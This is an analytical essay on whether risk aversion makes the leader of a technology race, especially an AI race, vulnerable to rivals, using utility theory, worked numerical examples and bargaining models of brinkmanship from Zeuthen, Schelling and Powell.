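# How risk aversion can make the leader of a technology race vulnerable

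## The argument and the ideas it rests on

In a technology race, states or companies compete to be the first to develop a technology that would greatly increase their wealth or military power. The nuclear bomb was one such technology, and most of the recent research on these races concerns advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Being ahead usually seems to be an advantage, because the leader will probably finish first and rivals who see little chance of catching up may quit.

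Being ahead in a technology race can also, arguably, be a weakness. A leader that is about to get nearly everything it wants has little more to gain and much to lose from an accident or a war. If its rivals can cause such a disaster, or will take risks that it refuses, its caution gives them leverage. They may overtake it while it moves slowly, attack it before it finishes, force it to stop, or bargain for a share. Whether the leader is vulnerable in these ways depends on how it values gains and losses, and on what its rivals know and can do.

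### Leads and decisive advantages

The *frontrunner*, or leader, is the party closest to completing the technology. A *laggard* is a party that is behind but can still compete with the frontrunner or harm it. The lead is the distance between them, in time or capability. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) measure it as a "capability gap", which is zero at parity and has no upper limit. When both sides follow the same strategy, a wider gap makes the frontrunner more likely to win.

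How much a lead of months matters depends on how fast the technology advances. The five earliest nuclear powers tested their first bombs years apart, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Shulman and Armstrong, in an early abstract on AI arms races, argue that if AI systems began to speed up their own development, a rival trailing by only months could be many technological generations behind. A gap of that size might let the leader safely disarm even rivals with nuclear weapons.

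Such a leader would have a *decisive strategic advantage*, a position strong enough for complete world domination. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than the power to destroy or to threaten destruction. A laggard with no hope of dominating anyone may therefore still be able to destroy what the leader has.

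### Utility and risk aversion

Economists describe choice under risk by giving each outcome a number, its utility. A gamble's *expected utility* is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. On this account, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. An agent is *risk-averse* if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training AI systems to dislike risk, gives the example of an agent that takes a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble averages $50.

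The usual explanation is *diminishing marginal value*: each further unit adds less utility than the one before. A common formula for this is

u(x) = (x^(1−γ) − 1) / (1−γ), with u(x) = log x when γ = 1.

Here x is what the agent holds, log is the natural logarithm, and γ (gamma) is the agent's *relative risk aversion*. At γ = 0 utility is a straight line and the agent is risk-neutral, and the line bends as γ rises. At γ = 1 every doubling of x adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no upper limit. When γ is above 1, utility does have an upper limit. At γ = 2, for example, utility is 1 − 1/x, which stays below 1 however large x grows.

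A gamble with an even chance of paying 100 or 25 averages 62.5. Its *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount that an agent likes as much as the gamble. For the risk-neutral agent it is 62.5. At γ = 1 it is 50, whose logarithm is midway between those of 25 and 100. At γ = 2 the two outcomes have utilities of 0.99 and 0.96, which average 0.975, and the sure amount with that utility is 40. So only the agent with γ = 2 would take a certain 45 over the gamble. If every payoff were ten times larger, the certainty equivalents would be too, which is why economists call this form *constant relative* risk aversion.

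Forethought prefers a different curve for its purpose, *constant absolute* risk aversion, with u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw) for wealth w. An agent with this utility function treats a given dollar gamble the same way however rich it is. In one of Forethought's examples, an agent with α at one millionth is almost indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so it looks risk-neutral at that scale. Yet it would choose a 51% chance of about $3.94 million over a 50% chance of the whole universe. How a party gambles over small sums may therefore be very weak evidence of how it would gamble over a prize of world-changing size.

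Risk aversion also has other sources. Rank-dependent theories, which John Quiggin and Lara Buchak developed, let an agent give extra weight to worse outcomes. In the gamble above, such an agent might weight the possible extra 75 by a quarter instead of a half and add the result to the 25 it is sure to get. The gamble is then worth 43.75 to it, even if it values every unit of money equally. *Loss aversion*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979, means that losses from a reference point count for more than equal gains. Someone who holds 60 and counts losses double would refuse the same gamble, because the possible loss of 35 counts as 70, which is more than the possible gain of 40.

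Of these, only diminishing marginal value implies that the last part of a prize is worth little. An agent with rank-dependent weights may want the last unit as much as the first and still decline to gamble for it. Loss aversion can even make the last part matter more, because a leader that already thinks of the prize as its own would experience an equal split as a loss.

The phrase "worth little" can also mislead. Forethought points out that differences in utility describe only which gambles an agent prefers, not how hard it will work. A leader may refuse to take serious risks for the last part of the prize and still pursue it with full energy when doing so is safe.

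### A worked example

Suppose that two sides hold 1 unit each and that the technology makes 2,000. An unopposed leader takes 1,800 and leaves 200 to the laggard. An equal split gives each side 1,000. The numbers are only an illustration and come from no published model. The formula assigns these utilities:

| Holding | γ = 0 (linear) | γ = 1 (logarithmic) | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
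| 200 | 199 | 5.30 | 0.9950 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 6.91 | 0.9990 |
| 1,800 | 1,799 | 7.50 | 0.9994 |

Values can be compared only within a column. Suppose the leader can either take the equal split for certain or try for 1,800 and risk falling back to 1. A risk-neutral leader would accept up to a 44% chance of failure. With logarithmic utility, it would accept just under 8%, and at γ = 2, about 1 chance in 2,250.

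The same curve applies to the laggard, however, which is a problem for the argument. With 200, a risk-neutral laggard already has 20% of the utility gain it would get from an equal split. That share rises to 77% at γ = 1 and 99.6% at γ = 2. If utility bends sharply for both sides, neither has much reason to gamble. The argument then needs some other difference between them, such as a laggard that expects to end up with far less than 200.

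The example deliberately has nobody end at zero. When γ is 1 or more, the formula gives that outcome a utility of minus infinity, so the agent would refuse any chance of it, however small. Modellers who want to include extinction have to set its utility separately.

### Preventive attack and two kinds of pre-emption

Strategists and economists mean different acts by pre-emption in races. A *preventive attack* aims to stop a future shift in power. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) uses the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rivals may attack a state whose technology threatens to change the balance between them. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is a familiar example. Strictly, a *pre-emptive attack* is a strike on an enemy who seems about to strike first, but writers on technology races often use the term for preventive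 attacks as well.

In economics, *preemption* means launching before a rival does and involves no attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds on a tradition in which competitive pressure makes firms launch earlier than they would otherwise choose, until leading is no more profitable than following. The patent-race literature adds a variant in which a tiny head start is enough to make the follower drop out. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* finds that the follower need not drop out if it can leapfrog the leader, which becomes possible when firms learn of each other's progress late. As that delay shrinks to zero, a tiny lead again becomes enough to make the follower drop out. Transparency therefore helps the leader of a patent race, but it may well expose a leader to attack when its rivals have missiles.

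### The argument in premises

The case for the leader's vulnerability runs as follows.

1. The last part of the prize is worth little to the leader.
2. The leader fears disaster.
3. Laggards can overtake the leader or impose disaster on it.
4. Laggards know this in time to act.

Therefore the leader slows down, comes under attack, stops or shares the gains.

The four outcomes depend on the four premises to different degrees. A leader slows down because of its own caution, so that outcome depends mostly on premises 1 and 2. An attack depends mainly on the laggards' fears, and a reckless leader could provoke one just as easily. The leader's risk aversion still matters in that case because it affects whether the leader backs down before an attack.

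People dispute all four premises. Eric Drexler argues that abundant resources weaken the motive to fight over shares, which supports premise 1. *Superintelligence 28*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, agrees that humans have diminishing returns to resources but suggests that future returns may diminish less, for example if people could use resources to live longer. Some goals have no diminishing returns. Forethought imagines an AI that simply wants as many paperclips as possible. If it had an even chance of seizing the universe, it would agree not to try only in exchange for more than half the universe.

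On premise 2, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the danger of a shared catastrophe does not stop a race once it has begun. It treats the rival's advance as the default, so the leader faces the danger whether or not it holds back. Roussel and colleagues reach a different result by allowing the harm from losing control of an AI system to exceed the value of winning. If that harm is great enough, pausing is better even against a rival that keeps racing.

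*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' measured risk preferences did not significantly predict their later unsafe choices once the analysis accounted for race position and the history of play. This is evidence against explaining behaviour in races by temperament alone. But a laboratory game cannot put a civilisation at stake, and risk aversion may appear only when the stakes are large.

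Premise 3 combines two claims, and one can be true without the other. *Safety Not Guaranteed* addresses overtaking with a model of risky technology races between states. In that model, the laggard cuts corners when it is close behind and the two sides are highly adversarial. If the laggard is weak or the hostility is moderate, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. *Pause from behind losing heroically* assumes that the leader will not slow down enough for the laggard to pass it, and that the laggard would rather lose than see AI take over. On those assumptions, the laggard should be the one to pause.

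*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says it is hard to imagine China or the United States imposing disaster by going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. It acknowledges that either country might still risk nuclear war to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Cyberattacks are a less drastic means, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) notes that developers might learn to block them reliably, perhaps with help from AI.

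Premise 4 is partly about espionage and partly about belief. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from an AI policy think tank, predicts that China will track American projects closely and that American security probably could not prevent it. But it also says that scepticism about the approach behind today's language models seems more common among influential people in China than among those in the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would lower the risk of preventive war. A laggard could therefore have excellent intelligence about the leader's work but see no reason to act on it.

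The argument also assumes that finishing first brings something close to a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner would completely dominate the losers. If not, the leader has less to win, but laggards also have less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, the assumptions that make racing attractive to the United States also make war between great powers more likely.

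### Published models

No published model appears to derive all four outcomes from the leader's risk aversion. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, comes closest because it applies the formula for relative risk aversion to a race. In its model, two teams choose how much AI to use. More use raises consumption but lowers the chance of survival, and the loser receives only a fraction of the winner's consumption. The leader always wins. If its preferred level of use would not deter the follower from racing, it increases its use until the follower is indifferent between racing and losing.

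This can greatly reduce the chance of survival. In one of Currie's numerical cases, the loser gets 70% of the winner's consumption, and the lead is half of what an efficient outcome requires. The leader then uses 139 units of AI where a social planner would choose 40, and the chance of survival falls from about 67% to about 25% under the thesis's survival formula. Diminishing marginal value finally stops the follower, because extra consumption matters less compared with staying alive as everyone becomes richer. It therefore protects the leader's position in this model, and a larger lead makes the outcome better. The model doesn't include attacks or bargaining over shares.

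Other models contain other parts of the argument. In the "Subversion" region of Roussel and colleagues' model, a frontrunner that fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway pauses, while the laggard races to overtake it. This is very close to the first half of the argument, but the fear comes from the size of the loss rather than from risk aversion, and the model has no preventive attack. *Investment under uncertainty, competition and regulation* (2013) has risk-averse players and separate payoffs for leading, following and sharing, but it concerns firms deciding when to enter a market.

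Much of the rest of the argument does not depend on risk aversion. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two risk-neutral firms whose progress raises the chance of a disaster that would end all profits. When that chance is high relative to the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop, but only if the other stops too. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a model of contests with uncertain progress, the follower always takes the risky move, whatever its average return, while the leader avoids it when that return is low. The leader may therefore be careful and the follower reckless because of their positions in the race, even if they have the same attitude to risk.

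## How much the last part of the prize is worth

The first premise is that the last part of the prize is worth little to the leader. Eric Drexler's work on what people would do if resources suddenly became abundant gives a reason to believe it.

### A thousandfold growth in resources

Drexler set out the argument in a 2018 talk. When two parties divide a fixed stock of resources, whatever one gains the other loses. Moderate growth doesn't change this very much. If each side starts with 1 unit and the total rises from 2 to 3, both could gain, but if one side takes 90%, the other is left with 0.3, down from 1. If the total grows a thousandfold to 2,000 and one side takes 90%, the other still gets 200, far more than it started with.

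Drexler concludes that taking everything is only slightly better, in utility, than having a reasonable share. Trying to take everything is also dangerous because it will provoke the other parties. Given that risk, each party does best by aiming for a division that the others see as fair. He calls the outcomes in which everyone gains greatly "Paretotopia", after "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off.

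In the worked example, 44% of the leader's total gain in utility lies between 1,000 and 1,800 if utility is linear, 7.8% if it is logarithmic, and 0.04% if γ = 2. Each share equals the chance of failure that the leader would accept in that case.

The result depends on how much the total grows and how sharply the utility function curves. The table gives the share of the leader's gain that comes from having 90% of the total rather than half.

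| Growth of the total | Linear | Logarithmic | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 71% | 59% | 47% |
| 10-fold | 47% | 20% | 4.7% |
| 1,000-fold | 44% | 7.8% | 0.04% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 44% | 4.1% | 0.00004% |

With logarithmic utility, the step from half to 90% adds the same 0.59 units of utility whatever the total. Its share of the total utility falls only because the first half of a larger total is worth more. The argument is therefore strongest when a failed attempt would cost the leader that first half too. If the leader already holds 1,000 and failure would cost it only 500, it would accept up to a 46% chance of failure with logarithmic utility and up to 31% at γ = 2. These percentages stay the same if every holding is a thousand times larger, so abundance alone doesn't make the leader cautious if it can keep most of what it has after a failure.

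Drexler himself has doubts about logarithmic utility. In a footnote to his article *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he describes someone who receives $100,000 a year for personal consumption. Logarithmic utility values a rise to $200,000 as much as a rise from $100 million to $200 million. Drexler objects that most people would care far more about doubling what they have now than about doubling an enormous windfall. He concludes that a utility function that ignores the agent's present situation misdescribes real preferences over such a wide range.

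The example doesn't quite prove that people judge outcomes from where they stand, because a fixed curve with γ = 2 also makes the second doubling worth much less, by a factor of 1,000. But if Drexler is right that they do, the leader's restraint may not last. Someone with 1 unit may see little difference between 1,000 and 1,800, but once they have 1,000, another 800 may look like a large gain. The article therefore assumes that decision-makers in effect make a single choice, before the great expansion. A race that enriches the leader gradually would give it many chances to change its mind.

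### How much risk abundance is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (a 2023 working paper, published in an economics journal in 2024), Jones asks how much risk of human extinction is worth accepting for faster economic growth. In the paper's simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. As people grow richer, they value survival more relative to further consumption, so at some point they should stop using the AI.

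Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times annual consumption per person. With these rates, growth is ten times the yearly risk, so the best time to stop is when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. With logarithmic utility, this takes 40 years, over which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches about one in three. At γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. At γ = 3, the total risk worth accepting is 2%.

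Jones made up the yearly risks for illustration, and the answers are very sensitive to them. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the best choice is not to use the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility.

A richer model in the same paper treats extinction as a one-time risk at the moment of adoption. It compares AI with ordinary growth of 2% a year and gives the highest risk worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
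|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, because utility has an upper limit and fast growth already brings people close to it. This strongly supports premise 1 if γ is about 2 or more. At γ = 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption.

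Longer lives are an exception, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%. A leader might therefore want the last part of the prize if it would add years of life. But a cure is knowledge, which both sides can use at once, so an equal split might provide most of the benefit. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* makes a similar point about information goods in general.

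Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach similar conclusions about extinction in *The Economics of p(doom)*. With what they consider a realistic level of risk aversion, a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk. If the planner could not eliminate it, the best choice might be not to develop the technology. This result changes only if utility has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay a remarkable amount for safety.

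Both papers describe the choice of a single planner with no rivals. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a commentary that extends Jones's work, calls it "a big if" whether society could make such a decision collectively. The planner also doesn't have to give anything away. Jones's results suggest that an extremely rich future is not much better than a very rich one, but they don't show that a leader would let a rival have half of that future.

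### When racers become rich enough to stop

Currie uses Jones's utility function in a model of a race. In the main version, overtaking the leader always adds the same risk of extinction, but winning becomes less valuable as both sides grow richer, so the follower eventually gives up. Currie gives the example that accepting a 3% extra risk of extinction makes sense if it doubles yearly consumption from $1,000 to $2,000, but not for someone who already consumes $100,000.

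However, "rich enough" can mean extraordinarily rich. In the numerical case described earlier, which uses logarithmic utility, the follower gives up only when consumption has risen about a millionfold, compared with 55-fold under the best policy. With γ = 2 in Currie's formula and the other assumptions unchanged, the follower gives up after a rise of about 3.6-fold, and the chance of survival increases from about 25% to about 88%. So under the same premise, a race might calm down quickly or only after a very dangerous delay, depending on the value of γ, which nobody has measured for the people who would make these decisions.

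Faster growth also makes the race less intense in this model, because it enriches the loser as well as the winner. This fits Drexler's argument. But when Currie lets the follower start poorer than the leader, the follower races harder because it gains more from extra consumption. With extreme parameter values, a larger lead can then make the outcome less safe.

Currie is cautious about applying the model. The draft suggests that in a real race, rising danger would probably do more to deter the follower than the falling value of winning. Currie also finds it hard to imagine the United States persuading China not to race by promising that there will be enough growth for everyone. That promise depends on trust in how the winner will treat the loser.

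### An advantage that the United States did not use

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to take over the world. He gives several reasons why a project run by humans might not. People and governments usually have diminishing returns to resources. They may settle for a good enough result, or refuse some acts on principle whatever the benefit. They may also be too unsure of the consequences to act, or unwilling to accept the downsides.

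Conspirators must also worry about one another. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article based on the chapter, describes a hypothetical movement with a 60% majority that can disenfranchise everyone else. A faction within that majority might then turn on its other members.

Of these reasons, only diminishing returns support premise 1 directly, and Bostrom's examples of them are weaker than they look. He says that a person typically won't stake all her capital on an even chance of doubling it, and that a state typically won't risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion. In both gambles the average outcome equals what the gambler already has. Even a very slightly risk-averse gambler would refuse them, so a refusal doesn't show that the last part of a large prize is nearly worthless.

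His historical case is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. The United States could, in theory, have threatened the Soviet Union with a first strike, or carried one out, to stop it from building its own bomb. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both argued for preventive war at times. Instead, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under international control, but Stalin rejected it.

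People disagree about whether this was a decisive advantage. In an online discussion of the chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), one reader suggests that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it built more weapons. Another replies that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities might only have led it to overrun the rest of Europe. A third thinks that risk aversion would have stopped the United States anyway if it faced an even chance of global supremacy or destruction.

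Comments on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, another forum discussion, raise more practical doubts. One commenter says the United States had fewer than 100 bombs as late as 1948. Another, citing the writer Schlosser, says it had barely a dozen and that most were unusable. American bombers were slow and would have had to get past jet fighters, while the Soviets had spread much of their nuclear programme across secret sites. Some American planners also expected the Soviets to take 10 to 20 years to build a bomb, so they could not have known how soon the monopoly would end. These claims come from forum users, not historians, and the estimates of the arsenal conflict.

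If they are broadly right, the United States may have held back because it lacked the means to win. Another commenter thinks it probably had a decisive advantage, but that killing millions of people would have been politically unacceptable when nobody could call it self-defence. Neither explanation assumes that the rest of the world was worth little to American leaders. The monopoly shows that a leader may not use an apparent advantage, but it is weak evidence for premise 1.

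A more advanced technology could also remove some of the reasons for restraint. Bostrom points out that a first strike would be far more tempting if a country could disarm all its rivals without killing anyone. Even a small gain might then be worth taking.

### Status, ideals and rulers

Drexler measures the prize in resources, but leaders may care more about their position relative to rivals. In the worked example, an equal split makes each side a thousand times richer and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. A leader that cares only about the ratio gains nothing from the split, so all of the prize's value to it comes from the increase from 1,000 to 1,800.

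Even a modest concern for status can greatly increase the last part of the prize's share of the leader's total gain. Suppose that the leader gives 90% of the weight to its own holdings and 10% to the logarithm of the ratio between its holdings and its rival's. If its utility from holdings is logarithmic, that share is about 11%, compared with 7.8% without the concern for status. At γ = 2, it is about 20%, compared with 0.04%. The weights are arbitrary, but when more wealth adds almost nothing to the leader's utility, even a weak desire for something else can decide what it does.

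Drexler replies that abundance can preserve existing ranks while making everyone richer. In an example from his talk, billionaires build starships while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. This may satisfy people who want to keep their rank, but not a leader who wants to rise above an equal. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* concedes that abundance reduces the problem only "to some degree" and that the desire for power over others remains a difficulty.

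Some moral aims also make the last part of the prize worth as much as the first. Someone who wants as many happy people as possible to exist may see twice the resources as twice as good, because twice as many people could live on them. One commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argues that the value of the future may depend largely on how much of the universe goes to those who would use it best. On that view, giving half of the universe to a rival could waste half of the future's value.

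Such aims can justify enormous risks. Jones imagines a world where a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling their life expectancy would double the population, so a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to achieve it.

But caring about the distant future can also make people more careful. In Jones's model with infinite consumption, γ = 2 and no change in life expectancy, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more of what people value. A leader with linear aims would accept much worse odds than one with a sharply bending utility curve, but in the worked example it would also share if trying for 1,800 had more than a 44% chance of returning it to 1 unit.

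It is also unclear whose utility should count. Economists choose values of γ to fit the behaviour of ordinary consumers, and Jones bases his estimates on the average American. A president or chief executive can already buy almost anything, so they are unlikely to be racing for more consumption. They may want a place in history, or they may expect to lose their job if the project falls behind. Such a person could lose badly from an equal split that is excellent for the country.

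There is some reason to expect rulers to be cautious too. Jones argues that richer people should be less willing to gamble with their lives, and the leaders of great powers live comfortably. They also depend on ministers, officers and engineers, who may refuse to help with a reckless plan. Bostrom warns that these restraints may be absent if an AI system makes the decisions, since it need not have diminishing returns to resources and would not have to hold a coalition together.

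### Security and the whole prize

A leader with no other use for the last part of the prize may still want it for safety. Von Neumann argued for attacking the Soviet Union for a similar reason. He believed that war would become inevitable once the Soviets had a nuclear arsenal, and he wanted to fight before the war could become more destructive. A rival that receives 1,000 units of a powerful technology might likewise use them to attack later.

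*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* replies that defence can be stable even between parties with unequal resources, so one side's resources need not threaten the other. Drexler's talk describes defensive systems that could not be used to attack. These would free states from the *security dilemma*, in which each side's preparations for defence look aggressive to the other. But the article leaves the detailed case for later, and Drexler acknowledges in the talk that policymakers don't yet find complete defensive stability credible. The prospect of such stability can reassure them only if they believe in it when they have to choose.

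Without such a defence, risk aversion can be a reason to take everything. Suppose that the leader could safely seize 1,800 units, while an equal split would give it 1,000 but carry some chance of a later attack that returned it to 1 unit. It would seize everything whatever the chance of attack, because 1,800 units are better than 1,000, but its main reason would depend on that chance and on how risk-averse it is. With logarithmic utility, avoiding the attack matters more to it than the extra 800 units if the chance of attack is above about 8.5%. At γ = 2, this threshold falls to about 1 in 2,250, because the extra units are worth almost nothing to the leader as wealth.

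Usually both courses are dangerous. If trying for 1,800 carries a 10% chance of disaster, a leader with logarithmic utility will share only if the chance of disaster from sharing is below about 2.3%. At γ = 2, it will share if that chance is even slightly below 10%. The more risk-averse the leader is, the less it cares about the size of its share and the more its choice depends on which course is safer.

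## Who can better bear the risk of disaster

A leader that cares more about safety than about the size of its share gives its rivals bargaining power. If they can make it dangerous for the leader to continue, the leader may give up part of the prize to remove the danger. But a disaster would hurt the rivals too, so the outcome depends on which side would accept more risk before giving in. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a way to measure this in 1930, and John Harsanyi later restated it in terms of utility.

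### The risk limit

In Zeuthen's theory, two parties have each made an offer, and each must either accept the other's offer or insist on its own. Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, explain the theory with a seller and a buyer who disagree about a price. If the seller insists, the buyer may agree or may walk away, which leaves both of them worse off than either offer would. Let p be the probability that the buyer walks away. The seller should insist if

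(1 − p) × u(own offer) + p × u(no deal) > u(buyer's offer).

Solving for p gives the highest chance of a breakdown that the seller would accept rather than give in. When a breakdown means disaster, this *risk limit* is

(u(win) − u(concede)) / (u(win) − u(disaster)).

The top of the fraction is what a party loses by conceding, and the bottom is what it loses in a disaster. The limit is therefore close to 100% for a party that finds conceding nearly as bad as disaster, and low for one that would still have most of what it wants after conceding. Because the limit is a probability and doesn't depend on the scale of either side's utility, it can be used to compare parties whose utilities cannot be compared directly.

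In the running example, suppose that the leader wants 1,800 units, the laggard wants an equal split, and a disaster returns each to 1 unit. The leader gets 1,800 if it wins and 1,000 if it concedes, while the laggard gets 1,000 if it wins and 200 if it concedes.

| | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's risk limit | 44% | 7.8% | 0.04% |
| Laggard's risk limit | 80% | 23% | 0.4% |
| Laggard's limit divided by leader's | 1.8 | 3.0 | 9.0 |

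The leader's limits are the chances of failure calculated earlier, and the laggard's limits are higher in every column. Both sides are competing for the same 800 units, which are four-fifths of what the laggard could have but less than half of what the leader could have. As γ rises, both become less willing to take risks, and the leader's willingness falls faster.

The laggard has the higher limit even at γ = 0, so part of the leader's weakness comes from having more to lose rather than from risk aversion. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, builds a model of bargaining on this effect. Two players each choose how tough to be, and toughness wins a larger share but makes it more likely that the talks collapse and both get nothing. Whoever has the larger share loses more from a collapse and so has less reason to be tough, which pushes identical players towards an equal split. If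 the players differ only in risk aversion, the more risk-averse one gets less. In Rasmusen's simplest example the talks collapse half the time, but the split is also equal in versions where a collapse is very unlikely.

Under Zeuthen's rule, the party with the lower limit makes the next concession, and it concedes enough to get the higher limit. Suppose that both sides are risk-neutral, the leader is demanding 1,800, and the laggard opens by demanding 1,500. The leader's limit is then 72% and the laggard's is 87%, so the leader must concede. If it lowers its demand to 1,400, its limit is 64% and the laggard's is 60%, so the laggard must concede next. They continue until they reach 1,000 each.

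This way of bargaining is strange because, as Dias and Vetschera point out, each party worries that the other will walk away, although neither is considering it. Neither has any reason to if a breakdown is the worst outcome for both. Saraydar (1965), in *Zeuthen's Theory of Bargaining*, objects that the parties "almost perversely ignore" the concessions already made and consider only total capitulation.

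Dias and Vetschera try to repair the theory by letting a party leave when it finds a better option elsewhere. They also give each party a level of *confidence*, which is how close it expects the final deal to be to its own offer. If neither side is risk-seeking, the more confident one does better, and only the ratio between their confidence levels matters. In the running example, two risk-neutral sides would normally split equally, but if the laggard were twice as confident as the leader, the leader would get only about 667. Pessimism can therefore reduce a leader's share as much as caution does, and outsiders might find it hard to tell the two apart.

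The table also assumes that both sides have the same γ. A leader with logarithmic utility has a limit of 7.8%, compared with 0.4% for a laggard with γ = 2. The laggard's limit would fall to the leader's at a γ of only about 1.3. So a fairly small difference in risk aversion can cancel the advantage the laggard gets from being behind.

### Threats that leave something to chance

A laggard cannot credibly threaten to make disaster certain. It would get 200 units by conceding and 1 unit from the disaster, so it would concede when the time came. Nuclear strategists faced the same problem once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after being attacked. Neither could plausibly threaten to bring about its own destruction over a political dispute, yet they continued to pressure each other in their disputes.

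In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Thomas Schelling (1980) calls his answer "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state can start or prolong a crisis that might get out of control. The state creates only a chance of disaster, and the other side has to decide whether to live with that chance. In the running example with logarithmic utility, the laggard could credibly create any risk up to 23%, and the leader would give in to any risk above 7.8%. At γ = 2, a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster would be enough.

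Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, turns this into a formal model of brinkmanship. A state's *resolve* is the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run in order to prevail. If prevailing is worth w, submitting costs s and disaster costs d, its resolve is

R = (w + s) / (w + d).

This is the risk limit again, with utilities of w for winning, −s for conceding and −d for disaster. Powell gives two conditions for using the model. Both sides must consider some outcome worse than conceding, and both must be able to raise the risk of that outcome without deliberately choosing it. A laggard whose only weapon is a deliberate, all-out attack doesn't meet the second condition.

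Powell compares a crisis to an auction in which states bid risk instead of money. The state willing to bid more wins, but the crisis lasts until the other one quits, so both face as much risk as the loser was willing to bid. A state that is sure to be outbid therefore has no reason to bid at all. If both sides know which of them has more resolve, the less resolute one gives way at the start and there is no crisis. By this reasoning, a leader clearly willing to accept less risk than its rivals would make concessions before they had done anything dangerous, and an outside observer might mistake those concessions for generosity.

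Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. Even then, states run much less risk than they would accept for certain victory, because holding out a little longer makes the other side only somewhat more likely to quit. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of about 1.5%.

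Powell also points out that brinkmanship does not require leaders who enjoy taking risks, contrary to a common misreading. The states in his model dislike raising the risk and do it only because they dislike backing down more. The historian Marc Trachtenberg's findings on the Cuban missile crisis fit this description. Leading officials believed that nuclear war could come without anyone making a calculated decision to start it, accepted some risk of it, and deliberately used that risk to limit Soviet options.

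In a technology race, the balance of resolve would probably be quite unclear, because it depends heavily on each side's γ, which the other side would have to guess. Raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the leader's limit by a factor of about 176, while the laggard's position gives it an advantage of only a factor of 3 to 9. Powell's model predicts dangerous crises when the balance of resolve is unclear. Even if the laggard has the advantage, the leader might not recognise it and so might not concede quietly.

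Powell applies the model to a confrontation between the United States and a small nuclear state. The United States is far stronger, but losing even one city would outweigh most of what it wants in a regional dispute, while the small state's rulers may be fighting for survival. Where the balance of resolve clearly favours them, they can deter the United States, and Powell expects it would generally not try to overthrow such a regime. Superior power doesn't give the stronger side more resolve if it cares less about the issue and can still suffer a terrible loss.

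The leader can try to reduce its loss in a disaster. If some form of protection left it with 100 units afterwards instead of 1, its limit would rise from 7.8% to 20% with logarithmic utility. At γ = 2 the limit would rise from 0.04% to 4.7%, well above the laggard's 0.4%. But Powell finds that missile defences give the United States only slightly more freedom of action unless they are very good. They also make it press harder in a crisis, which raises the chance of a nuclear attack. Unless the defences are extremely effective, the chance that weapons get through rises too.

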